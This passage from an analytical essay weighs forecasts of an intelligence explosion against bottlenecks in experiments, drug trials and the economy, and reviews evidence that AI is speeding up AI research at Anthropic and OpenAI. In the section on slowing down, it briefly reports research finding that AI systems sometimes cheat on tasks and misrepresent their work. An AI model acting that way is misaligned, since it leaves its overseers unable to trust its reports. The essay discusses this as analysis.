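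Cindy Wu argues that before AI can raise a score, somebody has to choose one that measures what they want and that a model can't cheat on. Wu thinks turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building AGI.

Patel replied that good ways to score general ability already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. They could even use a version of Hassabis's general relativity test with training material that stops at 1700. He added that breakthroughs in learning methods tend to spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also generates images well. They first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and these models are now useful in many other fields.

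The history of the transformer is good evidence that a method can spread. The proposed scores are less convincing, because a useful training signal must be accurate and take little compute to produce. A company could occasionally use the general relativity test as an exam, but each attempt would require training a whole model. Scoring predictions of unseen text takes little compute but, like scaling laws, is a poor guide to particular skills.

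Wu also argued that most AI progress comes from better data, and that Patel skipped over the difficulty of producing them. Patel had helped pay for a study on this by Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which used between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000 of computing. It compared data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better designs did. That supports Wu, but the data had improved mostly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating artificial text, which is ordinary machine learning work that an automated researcher might do. The study covered public data sets, so it doesn't show whether the same is true of the expert material that companies pay for and keep private.

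### Straight lines that may bend

Forecasters often plot AI progress on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling makes a straight line, and then extend the line. But growth towards a ceiling also looks almost straight on that scale for most of the way up. On the standard S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A quantity at 10% of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original rate, but it can double only 3.3 more times. Noise in a few years of measurements could easily hide a slowdown of that size.

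AI progress also depends on growth in training compute and software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while software has become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these amount to roughly a 13-fold annual increase. If training compute stopped growing and software kept its pace, progress would continue at about 42% of its present speed. A time horizon that now doubles every four months would then take nine or ten months to double, assuming it follows the combined growth. Software progress would probably slow too, because companies have been tripling their research effort every year to sustain it.

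Reinforcement learning may also make trends in AI progress look better than they are. Much of its benefit may come from letting models think for longer, which takes more compute every time someone uses them.

People who expect current trends to continue answer that past predictions of a slowdown have repeatedly been wrong. Naam grants that forecasters have often underestimated AI. He also argued in September that he saw no sign of progress accelerating, but two months later METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics responded that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster. If they are right, the trend depends more on spending than on automated research, and it will slow when spending growth slows.

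Noahpinion argues that AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years even if current trends simply continue, without an intelligence explosion. If so, the absence of a runaway loop would delay superintelligence by less than many sceptics suppose. The dates remain very uncertain either way because, as thezvi points out, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can greatly change when things happen.

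### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil holds several of these doubts. In the November debate that Patel hosted, he mainly doubted whether AI could keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. He had in mind an explosion that would require many tenfold improvements and bring roughly ten years of progress in six months.

Erdil had given other reasons in an earlier conversation with the researcher Matthew Barnett. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he thought that agency and common sense were lagging well behind other abilities, and by an unpredictable amount. Barnett saw only a few major gaps left. Erdil suspected that closing those would expose others that nobody had noticed, and that scaling up existing methods would not be enough.

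Kokotajlo answered in November that automated researchers would close such gaps themselves and soon produce systems that learn fast and flexibly from all sorts of experience. This is a good answer to the worry about hidden gaps, if research can close them. It is a weaker answer to Erdil's doubt about chips and data, because a shortage of those could stop the automated researchers from closing the gaps.

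In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil recalled a November 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Erdil expected AGI to take about three times as long as Cotra did, and she expected it to take about three times as long as Kokotajlo did. In 2025 Erdil still expected AGI in 2045 or later and didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, according to Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*.

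Erdil now gives a chance of up to 20% for an explosion before 2029 and a median of 2040 for full automation. If an explosion before 2029 also brought full automation, his forecast would imply roughly a 10% chance of full automation in each of the next two years. The yearly chance after that would have to average only about 4% to reach 50% by 2040. This pattern would fit a view that software will either take off soon or be held back by the slower growth of everything else.

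Erdil's forecasts for 2027 are still ambitious by most people's standards. He expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam (a large online games shop) and robots to fold laundry at about human speed. If both arrive on time, they will weaken the objection that AI can't cope with unfamiliar or physical tasks, but they won't settle whether advances in AI research can speed up further advances.

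### Slowing down on purpose

Companies and governments can also choose to delay superintelligence. OpenAI paused some or all training of its leading models twice in 2026, for two weeks or less each time. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in safety tests. A training pause delays research directly, but a shelved release may not, because companies use their new models internally before selling them.

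Noahpinion estimates that halving the rate of progress would move an intelligence explosion from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Untrustworthy AI could also cause an unplanned delay. Chan and colleagues report that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and a company that can't trust its automated researchers has to pay people to check them.

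## The case that experiments, institutions and adoption set the pace of innovation

Someone can expect superintelligence by 2030 and still doubt that medicine or the economy will then advance ten times as fast. Researchers have to run experiments, regulators have to approve products, and firms have to reorganise before they get much out of a new technology. If AI speeds up only the thinking, these steps soon take up nearly all the time that remains. Dario Amodei includes most of these steps in his own list of limits, but he expects AI to get around many of them within years, while many economists expect that to take decades.

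### The ceiling on a speed-up

Suppose nothing can shorten a share s of the time between having an idea and putting it to use, and AI makes everything else k times as fast. The whole process then goes

1 / (s + (1−s)/k)

times as fast. However large k becomes, the result stays below 1/s. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the whole path from idea to use. A tenfold speed-up requires s to be 10% or less. The thousandfold speed-up at the top of Sam Altman's range requires 0.1%. For a project that now takes ten years, that leaves less than four days for everything AI can't hurry.

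The share of research work that AI can speed up differs a great deal between fields. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guessed that deep thought and routine mathematical work make up perhaps 90% of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow a tenfold speed-up. The share is smaller in laboratory sciences. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall reports that scientists use AI a lot but get less help from it with lab work.

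Duraisamy adds that the shares may change once AI passes some threshold. The formula's main weakness is that it takes s as given, when people often find ways to shorten steps that looked fixed. For example, referees can spend months checking a long proof, but a proof checker can check it in minutes if someone has written it in a form the software can read.

Greatly speeding up one step of research can still do little to speed up the whole process. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* quotes Demis Hassabis describing AlphaFold's protein predictions as the equivalent of "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The world has about ten million researchers, so a billion years of work would take all of them a century. Biology didn't advance by a century that year. Knowing a protein's shape is one step among many, and nobody would have spent a century of the world's research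 on it.

Blekhman compares the present with the "productivity paradox" of the 1970s and 1980s, when computers spread through offices but productivity growth stayed slow. The comparison is better evidence that AI's effect will be delayed than that it will be small, because US productivity growth picked up in the second half of the 1990s.

### How long a new drug takes

Medicine is the usual example, partly because the stages of drug development are well documented. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010) estimated how long each stage typically takes at large drug companies. Finding a candidate and testing it in the laboratory and in animals took 5.5 years, the three phases of human trials took 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 years, and approval and launch took another 1.5, for a total of 13.5 years. If AI could shorten only the work before human trials, the other 8 years would remain, so s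 would be 8/13.5, or 59%, and the maximum speed-up would be a factor of 1.7.

Each row of the table keeps the changes in the rows above it:

| What changes | Years from start to launch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | None |
| All work before human trials becomes instant | 8 | 1.7 times |
| Companies run the second and third phases together | 5.5 | 2.5 times |
| Approval and launch take a month | 4.1 | 3.3 times |

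The speedups in the last two rows depend on companies and regulators as much as on AI, and they are still well below tenfold. A tenfold speedup would take a drug from first idea to pharmacy in 16 months.

That ceiling applies to how long each drug takes, but patients also care how many drugs arrive. In the same estimates, only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The second phase, which usually gives the first good evidence of whether a drug works, has the lowest pass rate, at 34%. If AI chose drugs so well that all of them passed that phase, the same number of trials would yield about three times as many medicines. If no drug failed at any stage, they would yield 8.5 times as many, even if the trials took as long as they do now.

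Companies can also run more trials at once. Ten times as many trials would bring roughly ten times as many drugs a year, after an eight-year wait for the first. But they would need ten times as many volunteers, doctors and clinics, which abundant AI reasoning doesn't supply. The wait matters more when researchers can't design the next drug until they know how the last one did in people, because they then can't run the trials side by side.

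Pfizer and BioNTech took their Covid-19 vaccine from design to emergency authorisation in the United States in about 11 months in 2020. They overlapped the trial phases and made doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. That is close to Amodei's one year for a drug that clearly works, but it is also close to the best possible case. The virus was spreading so fast that a trial with tens of thousands of volunteers could show a difference within months, and the vaccine drew on decades of earlier research. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease typically follows patients for about 18 months, and one to prevent it could take many years. Better ways of predicting the outcome from early signs might shorten these trials, but researchers would first have to check the predictions against long trials.

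### Ideas that get harder to find

The equation that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse used for technological progress has a term for ideas getting harder to find, and the evidence for it comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found that US research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, so growth fell to a little over half its earlier rate. Continuing to double the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Overall, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth steady.

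A thousandfold increase in research effort is about ten doublings. At the historical rate, the country would need that increase over 130 years just to keep growth steady. So even a very large number of AI researchers might produce less progress than their headcount suggests.

Economists disagree about what causes the decline. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) contrasts two explanations. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, while the White House science office appears to blame universities and funding agencies. The cause matters a lot for how much AI could help. If discoveries are harder to make, many capable AI researchers can at least help make them, but if institutions are at fault, those institutions might waste the extra work that AI does.

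A third possibility is that the average researcher has become less able because science has recruited so many more people. Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* cites a 2024 estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that this has lowered average ability by 37% to 53%. AI wouldn't have this problem, since the millionth copy of a model is as good as the first. But a fall of that size cuts research productivity by a factor of about two at most, which leaves most of the 41-fold decline unexplained, although the two measures aren't strictly comparable. Noahpinion's broader point is stronger, that chips would replace talent as the limit on research effort if agents could do the work.

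### More papers and the same progress

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Could AI slow science?* (2025), are not convinced that easy discoveries are running out. Researchers keep opening new fields, such as genetics and computer science, each with its own easy discoveries. They suspect that science has slowed partly because it produces too much.

Narayanan and Kapoor report that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while every available measure of progress was flat or falling. In one survey, scientists compared Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s and rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, even though the later ones took far more people and money. The share of each year's prizewinning discoveries that were under 20 years old fell from 90% in 1970 to 50% in 2015. None of these measures is very good. Narayanan and Kapoor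 acknowledge, for example, that the fall in the last one could mean only that committees are taking longer to recognise breakthroughs. Still, it would be surprising if so many measures had all missed a large acceleration in progress.

Their explanation is that scientists can read only so many papers a year. As more are published, scientists fall back on the work that everyone already cites, and an unfamiliar idea is more likely to go unnoticed. Researchers who need to publish steadily to keep their jobs then have good reason to avoid unfamiliar ideas. AI that makes papers easier to write would make both problems worse. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth.

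They also worry that a tool that predicts very well without adding understanding might help scientists prop up a bad theory for longer. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding another small circle to their model whenever it was wrong. The model with the Sun at the centre won because it was simpler, not because it predicted better.

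This part of the case looks weaker against superintelligence than against the tools of 2025. People can't read every paper, but an AI could, and it could pick out the strange but promising ones. Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence also concerns older machine learning, whose misuse led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. They say AI could help find such errors. The problem with incentives would remain as long as people decide which research gets money and jobs, because they reward whatever is easy to count.

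### Weak links in the economy

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, applies the ceiling to the whole economy. Making almost anything takes many different tasks, and doing one of them badly can spoil the result even if the others go well. Jones (2026) calls such tasks weak links in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. For instance, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

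How strict the limit is depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, this time between one task and another instead of between compute and researchers. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, those tasks account for a share p of the economy, and the amount of everything else stays the same. Output is then multiplied by

(1−p)^(−σ/(1−σ))

as long as σ is below one. With σ at 0.5 this is 1/(1−p), the formula for Amdahl's law. The results for other values are very different:

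| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 times the output | 1.02 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 1.2 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 1.8 times | 10 times | 10,000 times |

The top row of the middle column matches a result in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2% richer. The bottom row shows why Jones expects large gains to come late, once machines do the vast majority of tasks.

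The evidence that σ is below one comes partly from computers. If computing could easily replace other things, people would have bought enough more of it as it got cheaper to raise its share of the economy sharply. Slides for a talk at the Hoover Institution (2025) show that the share has stayed at a few per cent since 1985. That is decent evidence about past computers, but it doesn't establish whether σ is 0.5 or 0.8, and the table shows how much the difference matters. An AI that can do a whole job may also replace people much more easily than a spreadsheet can.

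Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, used the history of US industries to estimate the effects of automation. They found that, on individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The gain from automating a task therefore starts small and grows over time. At three points a year, a machine's productivity relative to a person's rises by about a third in a decade and 19-fold in a century.

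*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. Spread over 14 years, the 4% gain is less than 0.3% a year. Coey thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists and AI companies.

Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones accepts very rapid gains in capability and calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era. In the fastest scenario he considers, machines improve at every task at roughly the pace of computer chips, and economic growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds that too slow and expects at least 30%, mainly because its author thinks automation will come sooner.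 The economy would double in under six years at 13% growth and in under three at 30%, either of which would be unprecedented in a rich country.

### Acemoglu's estimate, and a different route to growth

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, reached a much smaller number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). It rests on a standard rule that the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy affected, times the average saving in cost. About 20% of tasks were exposed to AI, on estimates available at the time. Firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Experiments suggested a saving of about 27% on labour, or about 14.4% of total costs, since labour is only part of the cost. So

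4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

over a whole decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had mostly tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

The arithmetic in Acemoglu's estimate is sound, but its inputs describe the chatbots of 2023, which agents have since overtaken. If firms automated all of the exposed tasks and saved 80% of the labour, the same formula would give a gain of about 8.5% over the decade. That is 13 times his figure, but still less than 1% a year. A larger gain would require AI to do many more than a fifth of tasks, or to create new products and discoveries, and Acemoglu left a transformation of science out of his ten-year estimate. His figure is therefore a reasonable estimate of what modest tools would save, but it is little help in predicting what superintelligence would do.

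Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect much faster growth than Acemoglu does, but not mainly from research. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they attribute only about a fifth of recent growth in US labour productivity to research and development, and the rest to more equipment per worker, better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing know-how. They also argue that research takes much more than abstract reasoning. Scientists handle equipment, manage people and deal with surprises, and an AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs. On this view, the economy would start growing quickly because AI was doing ordinary work everywhere, without first needing a century of scientific progress in a few years.

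Their argument counts against the order of events that AI companies usually describe. It is a weaker objection to forecasts of rapid discovery in fields where research needs only a computer. Vastly more research might also achieve more than past growth suggests.

### Models in which growth explodes

Economists can also write down models in which growth keeps accelerating. In today's economy, adding machines without adding workers soon stops paying. On a common assumption, doubling the machines and keeping the same workers raises output by only about 26%. If machines could do all the work, including that of AI researchers and robot repairers, doubling them would double output. Let A be the output that each dollar's worth of machines produces in a year, and i the share of output that people invest in more machines. Then, ignoring wear and tear,

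growth rate = i × A

If people invested 30% of output and A were 1, the economy would grow by 30% a year. That rate is a common threshold for "explosive" growth, and about as fast as the self-building factories in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example.

Better technology raises A, which speeds up growth further, even though ideas get harder to find. With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse took from Bloom's work, if research effort grew by 30% a year, technology would eventually improve by 0.75 × 30% / 2.4, or about 9% a year, compared with 1.25% if effort grew by 4%. Growth keeps speeding up until something else runs short, such as energy, land or minerals.

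Charles Jones also helped develop this theory. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), which he wrote with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones, shows that complete automation can make growth accelerate without limit, but that growth can stay steady if people still do even some essential tasks. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it. Their main doubts included regulation and physical bottlenecks.

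The two camps therefore share much of the same economics. They disagree about whether machines will do everything or only nearly everything, and about how soon. Even if machines do only nearly everything, the economy could grow very fast for a long time before reaching a ceiling. If 90% of tasks became free and σ were 0.5, output could rise tenfold before the remaining 10% capped it. A tenfold rise over 20 years is growth of about 12% a year.

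### AI as normal technology

None of these models explains much about why a firm or a hospital would take ten years to use something that already works. That delay is central to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from adopting those products and reorganising around them. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the full economic and social effects to take decades.

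*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan, includes factory electrification as one of its cases. Many early factory owners replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else, which gained them little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, roughly 40 years after the first central power stations.

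In September 2025 they defended the view in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that giving people access to a tool is different from getting them to use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users were using one on any given day. Worse delays come from problems that no user can solve alone. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious.

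They also explained why self-improving AI had barely featured in the original essay. Many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, in laws, organisations and the physical world, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. For the same reason, they said, people shouldn't become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing new model or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. This means the view can't be judged on each month's news, but it also makes the view hard to test. They did firmly predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

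Their argument is weakest where the adopter is an AI company. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reads them as claiming that each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the last one. But Anthropic can use a new model to write code before hospitals adopt it, and METR's estimate that the company was progressing at twice its historical rate is hard to reconcile with such a wait. Second Thoughts also says AI trained on narrow tasks might pick up general skills and then need little feedback from the outside world. That would help AI research much more than drug trials.

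Over the following year, the two conceded more about self-improvement than about adoption. They had already acknowledged in a footnote to the September 2025 piece that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds "unless and until" a break of that kind occurs, but he doubted that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

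In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a new research organisation, STABL, in the essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and very capable models to be widely available. The first item on their research agenda is progress towards recursive self-improvement, which the 2025 essay hardly discussed. Their position has changed, but less than it might seem, because they had compared AI to electricity from the start and had said in 2025 that their forecast didn't depend on progress in AI stalling.

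They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they say AI can't yet do open-ended research. They think the heads of AI companies who forecast a century of progress in a few years often ignore bottlenecks altogether. This criticism is unfair to Amodei, who wrote at length about bottlenecks, but fairer to some of the others.

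Kapoor and colleagues are just as critical of people who treat the bottlenecks as permanent. They agree that clinical trials are an obstacle to curing every disease, but write that the useful question is whether testing could be faster. They ask what prevents drugs from being tested by computer simulation, and how regulators would have to change. They give the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers as a case where protecting the status quo holds back progress. If they are right, the eight years that a drug now spends in trials and approval are partly a political choice, and we can't predict that choice from forecasts of how clever AI will become.

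## How far AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies use AI heavily in their own research, but forecasters disagree about how much faster this makes AI improve and whether the effect will keep growing. Most of the companies' figures measure activity, such as lines of code, hours that agents run or the number of experiments, and a company could double any of these without getting a better model sooner. Evidence about the pace of progress is much scarcer, and much of the best is secret.

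### Code, agent hours and experiments

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude's share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

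Anthropic says eightfold is almost certainly higher than the true productivity gain. When code takes less effort to write, people write code they would previously have done without. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would probably never have spent four years of an engineer's time on them, so they didn't save four years of work.

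Code quality matters too. METR (2025) ran an agent on a few real software tasks and found that its code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review. AI-written code has probably improved a lot since then. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 but about as good by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

OpenAI says its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays in mid-August 2026 for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of running time per human workday, spread over many agents working at once. The total includes agents that other agents started, and it counts time an agent spends stuck on a mistake the same as time spent fixing a real problem.

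In January, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at customer prices. Each researcher who ran experiments was also running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute had grown a lot over the same period, which could explain part of the increase.

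OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work. Agents wrote much more research code than in January, monitored more training runs and gave more technical help, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of their output. Researchers were asking their colleagues for technical support less often, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions. These changes are better evidence of a real saving in labor than the running time, because they mean people no longer had to do some of the work.

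In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude was leading, as opposed to merely helping with. The company put the figure at 26% for August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on ratings by its own models. By Amdahl's law, if Claude's 26% took no time at all, the whole would go

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

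times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because people also use Claude for the other 74%, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time. The forecaster Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extended Anthropic's figures and found that research there could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. That is a long way to extend half a year of ratings, particularly when the last part of the work may be the hardest to automate.

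### How well Claude does at research tasks

Anthropic tests each new model on the same task: making the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Claude is therefore much better than people at this task, but the gain depends on how slow the code was initially. Anthropic warns against treating this gain as a speed-up of real training, where engineers have already removed much of the waste.

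A harder test asked whether a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. In these experiments, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. Researchers compare its score with a floor, which is the weak model's own score, and a ceiling, which is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers:

gap recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

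For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents recovered 97% after a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment themselves and shared their findings with each other.

The result is impressive, but the agents had about ten times as many working hours as the two people. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always tell whether an idea had helped. An AI company would need the result to transfer to full-scale models, and it did not transfer cleanly.

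Anthropic also tested a small part of research judgement. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to that point, and asked it what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

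The improvement between the two models, released about five months apart, is more informative than the 64%, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Based on both results, Claude would win more than half of all comparisons only if researchers chose badly at more than about two-thirds of such moments. Researchers presumably do better than that, so they probably still choose better next steps than Claude overall.

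### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6 that year, it announced that it had met the goal "according to our measurements".

The definition also doesn't specify how often the intern has to succeed or how much help it may have. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI used another AI system to identify the successes and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A month after the announcement, agents were still completing fewer than half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. A system like this could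 still save researchers a lot of time, but few people would trust a human intern with that record to handle a project lasting several days.

OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague instruction, according to the technology news site The Decoder. This is a very direct case of AI helping to build AI, though Luna was the weaker model, so Sol was not building its own successor. OpenAI's safety report on the models, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), placed both below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page report does not mention Sol's work on Luna.

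### Why researchers' own estimates are unreliable

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In informal polls on the company's Slack in October, staff with access to its most capable internal model gave an average answer of about 12 times, double the average from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

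A 2025 METR trial is the best reason for caution about such figures. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

That trial tested tools from early 2025, so its results are now out of date. METR tried to repeat it with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. They were probably the ones AI helped most, so losing them made the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents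 at once. METR still thought AI was likely helping developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier.

The mistake in the first trial shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI is saving them time. Estimating how much more valuable their work has become may be harder still, because AI may lead them to spend time on less important tasks. In a survey of AI users that METR (2026) published in May, METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR suspects this is because the staff had its earlier findings in mind.

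METR has criticized Anthropic's surveys in particular. In a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR later judged the October Slack polls very weak evidence too, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had put little effort into their answers, and even if each person had become 12 times as fast, the company as a whole might not have sped up by that much.

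### From faster coding to faster progress

A large gain in coding can turn into a small gain in AI progress because it passes through several stages and shrinks at each one. Suppose that a researcher spends half the week writing code and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The researcher then works

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8

times as fast. Now suppose that a third of the time a project takes goes on waiting for experiments to run, and AI can't shorten the wait. The project goes

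1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/1.8) = 1.4

times as fast. The last stage is the link between research and better models. AI also improves because companies train models with more compute. On the growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, better methods account for about 42% of progress and extra compute for the other 58%. If methods improve 1.4 times as fast and compute grows as before, overall progress goes

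0.58 + 0.42 × 1.4 = 1.2

times as fast. An eightfold gain has become a gain of about a fifth. The shares of time in this example are made up, and different ones would give a different answer.

Anthropic's coding figures can also support a larger effect. Kwa (2026), a note by the METR researcher Thomas Kwa, points out that the amount of code rose eightfold, which is not the same as each piece taking an eighth of the time. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, a researcher who had divided the week equally between them could never produce more than twice as much code, because by then the other work would take up the whole week. So the eightfold rise suggests that researchers are using extra code in place of other work, for instance by trying five versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which to try.

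Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. A simple calculation gives a similar answer. If code and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, and researchers still split their time equally between them, then eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and the conclusion holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. One reader of the note on the LessWrong forum described a case where that seems untrue. AI let the reader's team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before.

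### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 assessment is the best public evidence on how fast AI is improving. METR worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and improvements in training methods.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which software or another model can grade. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Researchers told METR that this came mostly from AI assisting people. AI could not yet make very important contributions to model training on its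 own, though there were early signs that this might change.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

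Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices in the analysis, and fell to 1.4 when models from every developer were included. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that other developers may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

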